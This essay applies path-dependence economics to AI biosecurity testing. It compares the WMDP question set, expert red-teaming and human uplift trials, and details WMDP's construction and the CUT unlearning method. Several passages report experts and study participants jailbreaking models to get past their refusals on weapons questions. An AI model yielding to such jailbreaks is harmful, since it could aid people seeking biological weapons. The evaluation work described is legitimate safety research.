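# Path dependence in AI biosecurity testing: published question sets as the default measure

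## The kinds of test, and what lock-in would mean

AI biosecurity testing tries to establish how much an AI model could help somebody make a biological or chemical weapon. Developers do much of it themselves, usually before they release a model, and report the results in the model card or system card, the technical document published with the model. Since 2024, many of these documents have given scores on published question sets, which anyone can look up and run. The best known is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice set. Specialists can also probe a model by hand, and researchers can give people a laboratory task and compare how far they get with and without a model's help. These methods take longer and cost more than question sets. Economists use the term path dependence for a process in which early choices change which later choices are worthwhile. Here, the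 question is whether the early popularity of question sets displaced the other methods.

### Why developers test at all

Biology is awkward for AI developers because helpful and dangerous answers draw on much the same knowledge. Many companies have published safety frameworks that commit them to testing for biological capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of that international review, says models can already write laboratory instructions, help troubleshoot procedures and answer technical questions. It also reports substantial uncertainty about how much these abilities raise the real-world risk, given the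 practical barriers to producing biological weapons.

Much of that uncertainty is about tacit knowledge, which is skill that is hard to put into words and that people usually learn by doing or from a mentor. An experienced cell biologist can often see that a culture is unhealthy before any instrument shows it, but would struggle to write down how. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), the report of a small laboratory trial, describes this as a practical intelligence that normally takes years of practice. If a model can pass some of it on, it lowers an old barrier to misuse. If it can't, even a model with perfect exam marks may add little to what a novice could do with a search engine. It therefore matters a lot whether a given test measures tacit knowledge or only written knowledge.

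### Four kinds of test

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2024) sorts most tests by method into benchmarks (question sets and similar fixed tasks), red-team exercises and controlled studies with people. Closed evaluations may use any of these methods, but they need their own row because keeping a test secret changes both its cost and what outsiders learn from it.

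| Kind of test | What goes in | What comes out | Cost of first use | Cost of each repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published question set | Questions with an answer key | A score, comparable across models | Low for the adopter: the authors have already paid for the questions | Close to nothing beyond computing time |
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists' hours with the model | Judgements, and examples of dangerous help | High: finding, vetting and briefing specialists | Nearly as high: each new model needs the hours again |
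| Human uplift trial | Participants, a task, a comparison group; sometimes a laboratory | The difference the model made to people's performance | Highest, above all in a laboratory | High: new participants, much the same months |
| Closed evaluation | Secret questions or tasks | A verdict or risk level, often secret too | High: the tester must build the material | Low if a machine can grade it, high if people must |

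The last two columns matter most for what follows. A question set is the only kind of test that a newcomer can use almost free, because someone else has already paid for the expensive part. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review from the European Commission's research centre, notes that developers see benchmarks as cheap and quick and may run them repeatedly while a model is still in training. No one runs laboratory trials with volunteers that way.

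The adopter of a published question set gives up closeness to the harm, because the score is a proxy for a dangerous ability that nobody has measured directly. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that validity declines along chains of proxies. In their example, halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm. They also found that 79% of the benchmarks reduce safety to a proportion of passes and fails. Their sample covers topics from bias to jailbreaks, so it is not direct evidence about biology questions. But the chain in biology is long, because a correct answer has to become useful advice, the advice has to reach someone able to use it, and that person then has to succeed in the lab.

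Question writers can aim at tacit knowledge, and the Frontier Model Forum lists questions about troubleshooting a failed step as one way to test for it. But writing an answer requires putting the know-how into words, so the exam leaves out any know-how that nobody has managed to articulate.

Expert red-teaming avoids some of these problems because the specialist can ask follow-up questions, change approach, and find dangers that no question writer thought of. Its weakness, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), is that an exercise tends to end once the model produces harmful text, without testing whether a user could do anything with it. Many exercises are also conducted in private and made public only as a brief summary, which doesn't give outsiders enough detail to reproduce them.

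Uplift trials are the only tests here that measure people's performance. Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than with the internet alone, so a trial needs a comparison group that has only the internet. Some trials are done on paper or on a screen, while wet-lab trials have participants do the physical work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares human studies ranging from a pilot laboratory trial with ten participants to its own exercise with 527 red teams. Small trials often can't produce statistically significant results, and the one in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* was too small to do so. That paper recommends that researchers stop treating significance as the main goal and instead study the mechanisms of uplift. This means observing where novices get stuck and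 what the model does or fails to do about it, which a question-set score cannot show.

The Frontier Model Forum's reporting brief gives the best account of what stays hidden in closed evaluations. It sorts information into public, trusted-network and private tiers. Results on public benchmarks should be published in full, while private test data should stay private. The brief recommends that the detailed methods of uplift studies be shared only within trusted networks or kept within the developer. This is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model helped someone may itself be hazardous, but it also skews the public record. A developer could spend as much on laboratory trials as on question sets, follow the brief exactly, and still publish reports in which the question sets look far more important. Counts of tests in published reports therefore reflect what developers disclose as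 well as what they test.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from existing studies, because the studies range from written benchmarks to laboratory work. It recommends separate measures for finding information, planning an experiment, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure. A question set can provide some evidence about the early items on that list, but testing physical execution requires someone to do the laboratory work. Tests that measure different things may not be rivals, and the theory of path dependence has fairly strict conditions for what counts as a rival.

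### QWERTY and increasing returns

The standard example of path dependence is the QWERTY keyboard, from Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). The paper defines a path-dependent sequence as one in which events long past, some of them mostly chance, can have an important influence on the eventual outcome. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, arrived at nearly the QWERTY order around 1870 while trying to stop his machine's typebars from clashing. At the start of the 1880s there can't have been many more than 5,000 of these machines in the United States. Rivals soon had designs without typebars, and a keyboard whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of those rival machines began to offer QWERTY too.

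David's explanation starts with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which its inventors had adapted to Remington's QWERTY machines. Touch typing created three conditions. The first was technical interrelatedness: a typewriter was worth more to an office if trained typists were available for it. The second was economies of scale, since each additional QWERTY machine gave the next typist more reason to train on QWERTY, which in turn gave offices more reason to buy QWERTY machines. The third was that the investment in training was hard to reverse. Retraining a typist was expensive, while changing the keys on a machine was getting cheaper, so manufacturers adapted to the typists.

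The parallel with biosecurity tests holds in part. A score means more when other models have scores on the same questions, which is both a kind of interrelatedness and a kind of scale economy. Irreversibility fits less well, because a team that swaps one question set for another needs new questions and some new code but doesn't have to relearn a skill, as a typist would. The closest equivalent to the typist's training, if there is one, is probably the text of safety frameworks and policies that refer to a particular sort of score, since those are slow to rewrite.

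W. Brian Arthur supplied the mathematics, in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and then in an article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Adopters arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them, the R-types, have a natural leaning to A; the other half, the S-types, lean to B. The order of arrival is random. What each gets from a technology is a personal base value plus a bonus for every earlier adopter. For an S-type, with base values *a* and *b* and a bonus of *s* per earlier adopter, the payoffs are

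A: *a* + *s* · *n*(A)  B: *b* + *s* · *n*(B)

where *n*(A) and *n*(B) are the numbers who have already chosen each. An S-type therefore abandons B as soon as A's lead, *n*(A) − *n*(B), exceeds (*b* − *a*)/*s*. From then on both types choose A, the lead only grows, and the process is over. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the sums with easy numbers: if people value their favourite at 10 and the alternative at 8, and every ten adoptions add 1, then a lead of more than twenty adoptions settles the matter for everybody. Until that point the lead wanders up and down like a gambler's winnings. Arthur showed that with bonuses that never stop growing it will hit one limit or the other with probability one, and that nobody who lacks the order of arrival can know which. A small subsidy to the loser afterwards does nothing.

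Three details in Arthur's set-up matter for biosecurity. First, technologies *compete* only if adopting one tends to displace or preclude the other. Second, the bonus from adoption has to keep growing; if it levels off, both technologies can survive. Comparability may well level off, because each additional model scored on a question set does less to help readers interpret the next score. Third, some technologies get worse as more people adopt them. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, where the good dam sites are used up first. Expert red-teaming could be similar if specialists with the right background and clearance are scarce and every developer wants them in the same month. Such a test would lose ground to question sets as the industry grew, even without an accident of history.

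### When is it a failure?

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis separate three degrees of path dependence. In first-degree cases, an early choice persists but does no harm, as when a boy parts his hair on the left one morning and does so for life. In second-degree cases, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known at the time that it would. In third-degree cases, people passed over an available option that was known to be better. They argue that only third-degree cases are failures that anyone could have remedied, and that examples are much scarcer than the literature suggests.

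In Arthur's second example, technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 for every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. B would overtake A after thirty adoptions, but each newcomer considers only today's values and so always picks A. Liebowitz and Margolis object that the outcome depends on what people know. If adopters know how the values grow and expect many others to adopt, they will choose B from the start. If only one person knows, and that person can own B, they can profit by paying early adopters to choose it. With a hundred adopters expected, B's owner could afford to spend 2,090 on inducements and A's owner only 1,450. Lock-in to the worse option therefore requires that adopters don't know which option will become better, that someone else does, and that this person can't profit from knowing.

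Defenders of path dependence replied, in part, that foresight is scarce. Puffert points out that people cannot foresee the later payoffs of new and unproven techniques. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, insisted that path dependence and market failure are separate ideas, and that judging the harm means specifying a counterfactual, the whole path that events would otherwise have taken. The critics argued well about the keyboard itself. According to Puffert, they showed that the experiments behind the rival Dvorak layout's reputation were dubious, and cited ergonomic studies that put its advantage at two to six percent at most. Their account of how QWERTY won was weaker, because they never addressed David's point about who was teaching typing.

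The critics' standard seems the right one for biosecurity tests, but in *Path Dependence* (1998) they concede that less is known about path dependence outside markets, where much of this testing takes place. No company owns the uplift trial as a method or profits when a competitor runs one, so the profit motive that rescues B in their example is weak here. Sponsors can still step in. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, the Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit concerned with pandemics, are paying for a large wet-lab study, which is roughly what a sponsor of B would do.

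Lock-in means a state in which users stay with an option although a better one exists, because anyone who switched alone would be worse off. If switching together would be just as bad, the other option is not better, and the users are not locked in.

### An illustrative example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a published question set is worth 3 to a developer after costs, and an uplift trial is worth 5, if no one else has adopted either test. Each earlier adopter of a test adds 1 to its value, because the developer can then compare results.

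A developer with no predecessors should run the trial. But if the first three developers happen to pick the question set, perhaps because a release date is close and no laboratory is free, the fourth gets 3 + 3 = 6 from the question set and 5 from the trial, so it sensibly picks the question set. If the first three had run trials, the fourth would have gotten 5 + 3 = 8 from the trial and 3 from the question set, and would have run the trial.

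If the question set then reaches saturation, meaning most new models score near the top and it no longer separates them, its own value drops to 0. With three earlier adopters, the fourth developer gets only 3 from it, against 5 from the alternative, and leaves, so the early accident no longer matters. With six earlier adopters, the next developer gets 6, against 5, and stays with an uninformative test only because the other developers have published scores on it.

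Suppose the seventh developer also adopts the question sets. Staying with them is then worth 6 to each developer, and switching to trials alone is worth 5. If all seven switched together, and trials gained from shared use in the same way, each would get 11. That is lock-in in the strict sense, and the seven might escape it by agreeing to switch together. But trials may not gain from shared use in the same way. If results from different laboratories, tasks and participants can't be compared, the gain could be close to zero. A joint switch would then be worth about 5, and the developers would lose nothing by staying, though one might still doubt that comparing saturated scores is worth 6. Whether staying is a failure depends on how much trials gain from shared use, which no one has measured.

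The keyboard example also differs from AI testing because a typist learns only one keyboard, while a developer can use both a question set and a trial. The Frontier Model Forum lists eighteen public evaluations from 2023 and 2024, six of which combine methods. The entries for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o each pair a benchmark with a controlled study. This weakens the case for lock-in considerably. The case holds only where the two kinds of test draw on the same budget, the same few staff, or the limited attention of the people who decide on a release. Attention may be the scarcest of these, because question sets cost so little to run.

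*Devising ML Metrics*, a 2022 blog post by Dan Hendrycks that Thomas Woodside helped to draft, is a guide to designing benchmarks that researchers will take up. The Center for AI Safety, which later helped build WMDP, published it. The post says benchmarks have "strong preferential attachment dynamics", meaning that the most used are the most likely to be used further. It recommends a single headline number and infrequent updates, so that scores stay comparable over time, and it warns against human feedback in the evaluation, which is expensive and requires academics to go through an ethics board. This is sensible advice for machine-learning research in general, but some of it would also strengthen the increasing returns that Arthur describes.

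### What lock-in predicts

If lock-in happened, users should have kept running question sets after they knew the sets had stopped working. Such continued use is easy to find, but one can read too much into it. Repeating a test takes almost no effort, so a saturated set can stay in reports out of habit without taking resources from other tests. Continued use is stronger evidence of lock-in if a developer still bases decisions on the score.

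Under lock-in, alternatives should also have become scarcer than they would otherwise have been. This displacement is hard to show because it depends on what would have happened without lock-in. The number of trials could rise despite displacement, or fall for other reasons, such as expense. Better evidence would be a budget, staffing decision or plan in which a question set replaced a trial.

Lock-in requires that a developer that drops the common question set loses something it would have kept if the others had dropped it too, such as a comparison with competitors or an easy way to satisfy a policy that mentions the score. If developers start and stop using the question sets without penalty, there is no lock-in, however popular the sets are.

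The last prediction is that the order in which the tests arrived mattered. If a good laboratory protocol had been ready and free in early 2024, and the question sets had arrived a year late, testing today should look different. If cheap automated tests would have become the default from any starting point, then cost explains the outcome and the order of arrival adds little. This prediction is the hardest to check because events happened only once. The nearest available substitute is to compare developers, or governments, that began with different tests.

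## 2023 to early 2024: expert testing and human studies came first

Expert testing and human studies mostly came before published question sets. This is closer to the reverse of the simplest story of lock-in, in which cheap question sets arrive first and costlier methods never catch up. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, nineteen months before the WMDP question set came out. By the end of January 2024, researchers had also published two randomized studies of whether a language model helps people plan a biological attack.

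### Expert red-teaming in 2023

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, released with the model in March 2023, more than 50 experts in fields from law and education to chemistry and biological risk helped test GPT-4. Those who looked at weapons put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. They finished their research sooner with GPT-4, sometimes by several hours, and lost no accuracy. They also found many of its answers too vague to use, and longer answers were more likely to contain mistakes.

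This was a rough forerunner of an uplift trial, but outsiders learned little about how it worked. Gaulkin (2023) reported in *What happened when WMD experts tried…*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that none of the testers the magazine contacted would give details of the specific tests. One of them, Lauren Kahn, who studies how AI could lead to unintended conflict, had spent about 10 hours with the model and "didn't think it was that scary". A specialist's impression is useful, but another specialist might have formed a different one.

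OpenAI relied on people to test the same release for weapons risks, and used automated tests for hate speech, self-harm advice and other breaches of its content policy. It had built the automated tests to speed up testing during training and to make models easier to compare.

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes a six-month project on biology in which the company spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity specialists. They first worked out what information is dangerous, how the pieces have to fit together to cause harm, and how accurate a model's answers must be to matter. Then they learned to get round the model's refusals (jailbreak it) through a secure interface that lacked the usual monitoring. The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level, though not often in most areas, and larger models did better. Anthropic judged that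 the help to a bad actor was probably small at the time but could become a real danger within two or three years. It kept the details private and described no comparison group, so readers could not check much of this.

Anthropic always intended to turn the experts' work into tests it could repeat at scale. In the same post, it said an important objective was to "build new, automated evaluations based on expert knowledge", and it had already built some quantitative tests. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) described the process a year later. Specialists describe a threat and test for it by hand, they standardize the methods that work, and a language model then writes hundreds or thousands of variations. If this is how it worked in practice, the automated tests were based on the experts' work, and more automated testing doesn't necessarily mean that anyone had stopped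 using experts.

Google also combined the methods. Its report *Gemini* (2023) describes domain experts judging answers to 50 adversarial questions each on biological, radiological and nuclear risks, alongside multiple-choice questions with fixed answers. Google appears to have revised that passage after first posting the report in December 2023, so we can't tell from it whether Google used the multiple-choice questions before WMDP.

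### A classroom exercise and a controlled study

Red-teaming can establish that a model gives dangerous answers, but whether those answers add anything to a web search is a separate question. A classroom exercise at MIT shows how easily the two are confused. Three groups of three or four students without scientific training spent one hour asking chatbots how someone could cause a pandemic. In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) reported that the chatbots guided the students through the early stages of a plan, and concluded that such models would make pandemic agents widely accessible once scientists had credibly identified them.

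That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. The exercise had no control group, and the students could use search engines on their own devices and had already heard experts talk about biological risk. The paper calls the work a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of experiments. Still, it made the question understandable to people outside the field, and both controlled studies that followed cite it.

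The earlier of the two was *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), from RAND, an American policy research organisation. Teams of three people played attackers and wrote a plan. Three teams, which the report calls cells, worked on each of four scenarios. One cell had only the internet, one had the internet and a language model labelled LLM A, and one had the internet and a second model, LLM B. Each cell had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Three extra cells, with different mixes of experience, brought the total to fifteen.

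Eight experts scored the plans, four for biology and four for security, on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They first scored alone and then met for two days, where whoever had given a plan its lowest mark explained why, followed by whoever had given the highest, before everyone scored again. The viability of a plan was the geometric mean of its two scores:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

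This punishes a plan that is strong on one side only. One cell got 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gives a viability of 2.37, where an ordinary average would have given 2.88. The results for the twelve main cells were:

| Access | Cells | Mean viability | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 | | |
| Internet and LLM A | 4 | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
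| Internet and LLM B | 4 | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Both models together | 8 | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

With a p-value of 0.64, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about two times in three. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the capabilities of the models of summer 2023. No plan, with or without a model, scored in the range they call satisfactory.

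The null result is limited evidence because the study could detect only a difference of about one point or more. Its authors estimate that detecting a difference of 0.22 would have taken ten times as many cells. That may be too low, because precision grows only with the square root of the sample size, which implies about twenty times as many. A cell's members also mattered more than its tools. The highest score, 5.24, went to an extra cell of people skilled at jailbreaking, but the chat logs suggested that they owed it to diligent reading of academic papers. Their plan also skipped the group discussion, which lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Two extra cells whose members knew little about biology or language models came last and third from last, even though they had a model to help them.

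Refusals also limit what the study can show. LLM A declined so many detailed questions that its users fell back on Google, and one cell found it hard to use even as a research assistant. LLM B answered more readily, but its users lost time checking its answers. The study is therefore decent evidence about two products as the public could use them in 2023, but much weaker evidence about what the underlying models could do for someone who had removed the safeguards. The authors note that they tested no such model.

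### OpenAI's study with 100 people

OpenAI tried to fix several of these problems in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published days later on 31 January 2024. It tested 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the other half had the internet and GPT-4. Everyone worked individually on five tasks, one for each stage from the idea to the release of an agent, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks and the marking scheme, and the human graders didn't know who had used the model.

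GPT-4 raised the experts' mean accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Mean scores for completeness, meaning whether an answer included the details needed to carry out each step, rose by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. The model made no clear difference to speed, originality or how hard people found the tasks.

None of the gains was statistically significant, though accuracy came close. When researchers make many comparisons, one is likely to look significant by chance, so OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold by the number of comparisons. OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that, with no correction. It also argued that ordinary significance tests are poorly suited here because they are designed to prevent false alarms, and a missed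 danger could do far more harm. That seems right, but it doesn't establish that the 0.88 gain was real. With about 25 people in each group, the study could detect only very large effects.

The experts and students used different versions of GPT-4, so the results don't prove that experts gain more than beginners. The experts had a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard one and spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals. The gain in completeness may also be because models write at length, while people who find a detail online don't always copy it down.

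OpenAI said it had used people because they can rephrase a question, catch a mistake and follow up. It contrasted this with "automated benchmarking", in which a model gets a fixed list of questions and a hardcoded answer key. So about five weeks before WMDP appeared, a leading developer had publicly explained why a question set was not enough to measure access to dangerous information.

### What the next developer could not reuse

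These studies were hard to repeat. OpenAI wrote that human evaluations of this quality are expensive, and that it had looked for savings but found few because most of the cost came from security and participants' time. All 100 participants had to be US citizens or permanent residents, pass a criminal background check and sign a confidentiality agreement, and the experts worked at a secure site without their phones. RAND's twelve main cells could work up to 2,880 hours in total, not counting the time needed to score their plans. Ten times as many cells could have taken up to 28,800 hours to test two models that their developers would soon replace.

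Each new human study teaches another group of people something about making biological weapons, and the number of people taught grows if every developer runs its own study. OpenAI said it kept its sample small partly because it wanted a test it could repeat, but the small sample left the result inconclusive. Question sets that machines answer and mark can be repeated without teaching more people this information, at least once the sensitive material has been removed.

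OpenAI ran another human test in 2024, with experts and novices, for its *GPT-4o* system card. But such tests did not become routine across the industry. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers and listed a trial for Anthropic but none for the other six. OpenAI was among the six despite its earlier studies, so the list probably reflects what developers had done for recent models.

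The results also couldn't be compared across studies. RAND deliberately left its two models unnamed, OpenAI tested only its own, and a change of 0.88 on one study's scale can't be compared with a change of −0.22 on the other's. Red-teaming results were hard to compare too. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) called red-teaming "more art than science" and said that it lacked a standard process and therefore a shared baseline for comparing models. Some of the work also required people with security clearances, who might not be allowed to tell the developer everything they had found.

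The studies were only partly secret. Mouton and colleagues printed their scale and every cell's score, and OpenAI released raw data, so anyone could redo the arithmetic. But OpenAI withheld the full task list and the marking scheme, for good reasons, so outsiders could not judge whether the tasks were the right ones or give them to a different model.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) make this complaint in *The WMDP Benchmark*, the paper that introduced the question set. They cite the work by Anthropic, OpenAI and RAND and describe developers' existing evaluations as "private, manual, and highly-specific". They add that a model that does badly on a few particular routes to a weapon may still be dangerous on others. Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who conceived the classroom exercise, is a co-author, so the team was familiar with testing that involves people.

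Before standardized biosecurity tests arrived, Mouton and colleagues warned that too much standardization in red-teaming produces "brittle solutions", which hold up against a short list of expected threats but fail against others. In a post, Anthropic had also listed faults in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of general knowledge: the questions may appear in training data, trivial format changes can shift accuracy by about 5%, and companies run the test in different ways. The same post shows why such tests spread anyway. MMLU was ready to use, while a test of social bias took one of the company's best engineers a full week to set up. An outside audit of whether Anthropic's models could act autonomously required so much staff support that it diverted resources from the company's own evaluations.

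### What the order of events does to the lock-in story

In Arthur's model, each adopter makes a method more attractive to the next. Developers adopted red-teaming and human studies first, but these methods gained almost nothing from this effect. A developer reading OpenAI's study in February 2024 could not run the same tasks, and scores from its own tasks would not have been comparable. Question sets came later, so any advantage they had over the older methods came from being public and repeatable.

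This weakens the argument that chance decided the outcome. If private expert work gains no advantage from earlier use, question sets would probably have spread whichever method came first. But the size of that advantage depended partly on developers' choices. They could have agreed on one set of tasks and shared it privately, so that each human study made the next one cheaper and easier to interpret. Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote of sharing findings or methods, but neither described a common set of tasks.

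Lock-in also remains possible in two narrower forms. First, question sets were in use before wet-lab trials with novices, which date from 2025 and 2026; neither RAND nor OpenAI had participants do laboratory work. Second, any better question set that came later would have to compete with one that already had published scores. When Li and colleagues released their question set, they wrote that the lack of a public benchmark was holding back research on removing hazardous knowledge from models.

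## March 2024: how WMDP was built and what its score can show

Unlearning means removing knowledge from a trained model. Li and colleagues built WMDP partly to check whether unlearning works, and partly to estimate how much hazardous knowledge a model has. The questions work fairly well for checking unlearning, but estimating hazardous knowledge is harder because the questions also had to be safe enough to publish.

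### Why unlearning needed a public test

In early 2024, developers mainly handled dangerous requests by training models to refuse them. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, so a jailbreak can still extract it. Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge itself, so that even a jailbroken model couldn't provide it. Earlier unlearning research had mostly targeted particular documents or facts, often for privacy reasons, and no one had shown that unlearning could remove a whole area of dangerous science. Testing this would require asking a model the same questions before and after unlearning, and researchers outside the big companies had no suitable questions.

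A shared set would also let people compare models. The data company Scale AI built WMDP with the Center for AI Safety. Alexandr Wang, then Scale AI's chief executive, told TIME in March 2024 that people had lacked a clear test for comparing the dangers of different models.

The WMDP team also had a policy motive. According to *Removing hazardous knowledge from AIs*, the project's page on the grant-making site Manifund, the team planned to pass its findings to NIST, the US standards agency, which was then working on standards for powerful models. Dan Hendrycks, who advised the project and backed the grant, wrote that the timing was right for research to help shape regulation. WMDP's later influence is therefore not much like the accidents in David's typewriter story, since its makers wanted a standard and chose a time when one might be adopted. They didn't necessarily want it to replace other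 tests, though. An appendix to the WMDP paper suggests that a high score could be a reason to bring in expert red-teamers.

### Writing questions that are safe to publish

The obvious way to test for dangerous knowledge is to ask about it directly, but anyone who published such questions with their answers would be handing out some of the knowledge. Li and colleagues therefore sorted knowledge into three levels. General science is at the bottom, and a model should keep it. Instructions for weapons are at the top. WMDP's questions come from the expert knowledge in between, and they stand in for the top level in three ways:

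- A *precursor* is something a person would have to learn before learning the dangerous thing.
- A *neighbour* is close to the dangerous thing in subject, but on the safe side of the line.
- A *component* is one part of a dangerous whole. The paper's example is a cyberweapon, which has several parts that a person must understand.

Before writing any questions, the experts drew up threat models, which are accounts of how an attacker might proceed and where a language model could help. The biology threat model concentrates on agents that spread from person to person. It runs from the first idea, through a repeated cycle of designing, building, testing and learning, to the release of an agent. The questions cover these stages unevenly because the team limited what it asked where it thought publication would be risky. The team added nothing on the release of possible pandemic agents beyond what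 questions about historical weapons already covered.

For part of the building stage, the team chose knowledge that "a low-skilled actor can readily obtain through routine online sources". This makes the questions safer to publish but also limits what a right answer can show, because a model that repeats what anyone can look up provides little uplift, except perhaps by saving time.

At least two experts from different organizations checked each question for quality. Experts also flagged questions they thought were sensitive, and the team dropped these immediately. For biology and chemistry, two more experts then judged whether each question revealed sensitive information. Finally, outside lawyers helped the team assess the whole set against US export controls, which restrict sharing some technical information as well as selling goods.

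Building the question set cost more than $200,000, or about $48 for each of the 4,157 questions in the first release. Anjali Gopal, a biosecurity researcher and co-author, told TIME that a lot of the experts' work went into finding questions that would test for dangerous knowledge and still be safe to publish. Later users don't have to pay for any of this work. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a page in the British government's open library of AI tests, gives a single command that runs all the questions on one subject and reports the share the model got right.

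The paper says that the biology questions cover some kinds of tacit knowledge, such as how to troubleshoot an experiment. But Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, thought that many of the questions resembled a science quiz. They suggested that this might be because the set was designed for unlearning. That seems plausible, since someone testing an unlearning method needs many questions spread across a field, each with one clear answer, and doesn't much need them to resemble laboratory work.

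Li and colleagues also answer the more basic objection that the real obstacle to a biological weapon is getting materials and equipment. They argue that laboratory automation and outsourcing may make these easier to get, and that some knowledge helps people get around the obstacle. They add that knowing about a more dangerous agent raises the expected harm even if materials and equipment stay just as hard to get. These are decent reasons to measure knowledge, but they don't establish how much risk a higher score adds.

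### From 4,157 questions to 3,668

Accounts of WMDP give two different question totals, each correct for its date, because the team released 4,157 questions in March 2024 and removed some of them seven weeks later.

| Subject | First release | From 23 April 2024 | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,520 | 1,273 | 247 |
| Cybersecurity | 2,225 | 1,987 | 238 |
| Chemistry | 412 | 408 | 4 |
| Total | 4,157 | 3,668 | 489 |

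The team explained the cuts in a notice with its code, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, keeps a copy. The team removed some cybersecurity questions because their length made them awkward to run. It removed some biology questions because they had "insufficient dual-use potential", meaning they tested ordinary biology, and it thanked people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI in connection with this. The grant application had already described the risk that contractors might write general biology or chemistry questions, which would be useless for unlearning.

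The biology set shrank by about a sixth, which is a lot for questions when two experts had checked each one. Outsiders could point out the problem only because the questions were public, unlike the tasks in OpenAI's human study. The cuts barely changed the score of Yi-34B, a model anyone can download and the larger of the two in the first round of experiments. It got 76.3% of the biology questions right in the first version of the paper and 75.3% in the revised one.

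The smaller set has since stayed fixed. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on a new unlearning method, uses the same 1,273, 1,987 and 408 questions, so its results are easier to compare with earlier ones. This is the kind of increasing return Arthur described, though it operates among unlearning researchers, who don't decide whether to release a model.

### What unlearning did to the scores

Each question has four possible answers, so a model that guessed at random would get about 25%. To correct for this, suppose that a model can really answer a share *k* of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. Its score is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which rearranges to

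*k* = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

For Yi-34B's 76.3% in biology, this gives (0.763 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 68%. The same correction makes the effect of unlearning easier to see.

| Yi-34B, first version of the paper | Score before | Score after | Corrected before | Corrected after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 76.3% | 30.9% | 68% | 8% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 45.8% | 29.2% | 28% | 6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 72.9% | 69.0% | 64% | 59% |

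The correction is rough, because a model that can rule out two of the four answers will beat random guessing without knowing the right one. The wording of the answers may also give clues to some questions. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made a separate "robust" subset of the biology questions for this reason in *Deep Ignorance*. Memorization is another problem, because the experts drew many of the biology questions from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model that has memorized a fact may do as well as one that understands it.

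The method behind these results, which the team first named CUT, works on a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes as it processes text. The team measured the activations for the prompt "You are a novice at" some dangerous topic, subtracted those for "You are an expert at" the same topic, and called the difference *h*. It then trained the model on papers about dangerous biology so as to reduce

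forget loss = average of ‖ *new activations* − (*old activations* + *c* · *h*) ‖²

where *c* sets the strength of the push. This loss is small when the model's activations on dangerous text have moved a long way in the direction of the novice. A second term, the retain loss, grows if the activations on ordinary Wikipedia text change. The training reduces the sum of the two, with a weight α that says how much the ordinary text matters:

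total loss = forget loss + α · retain loss

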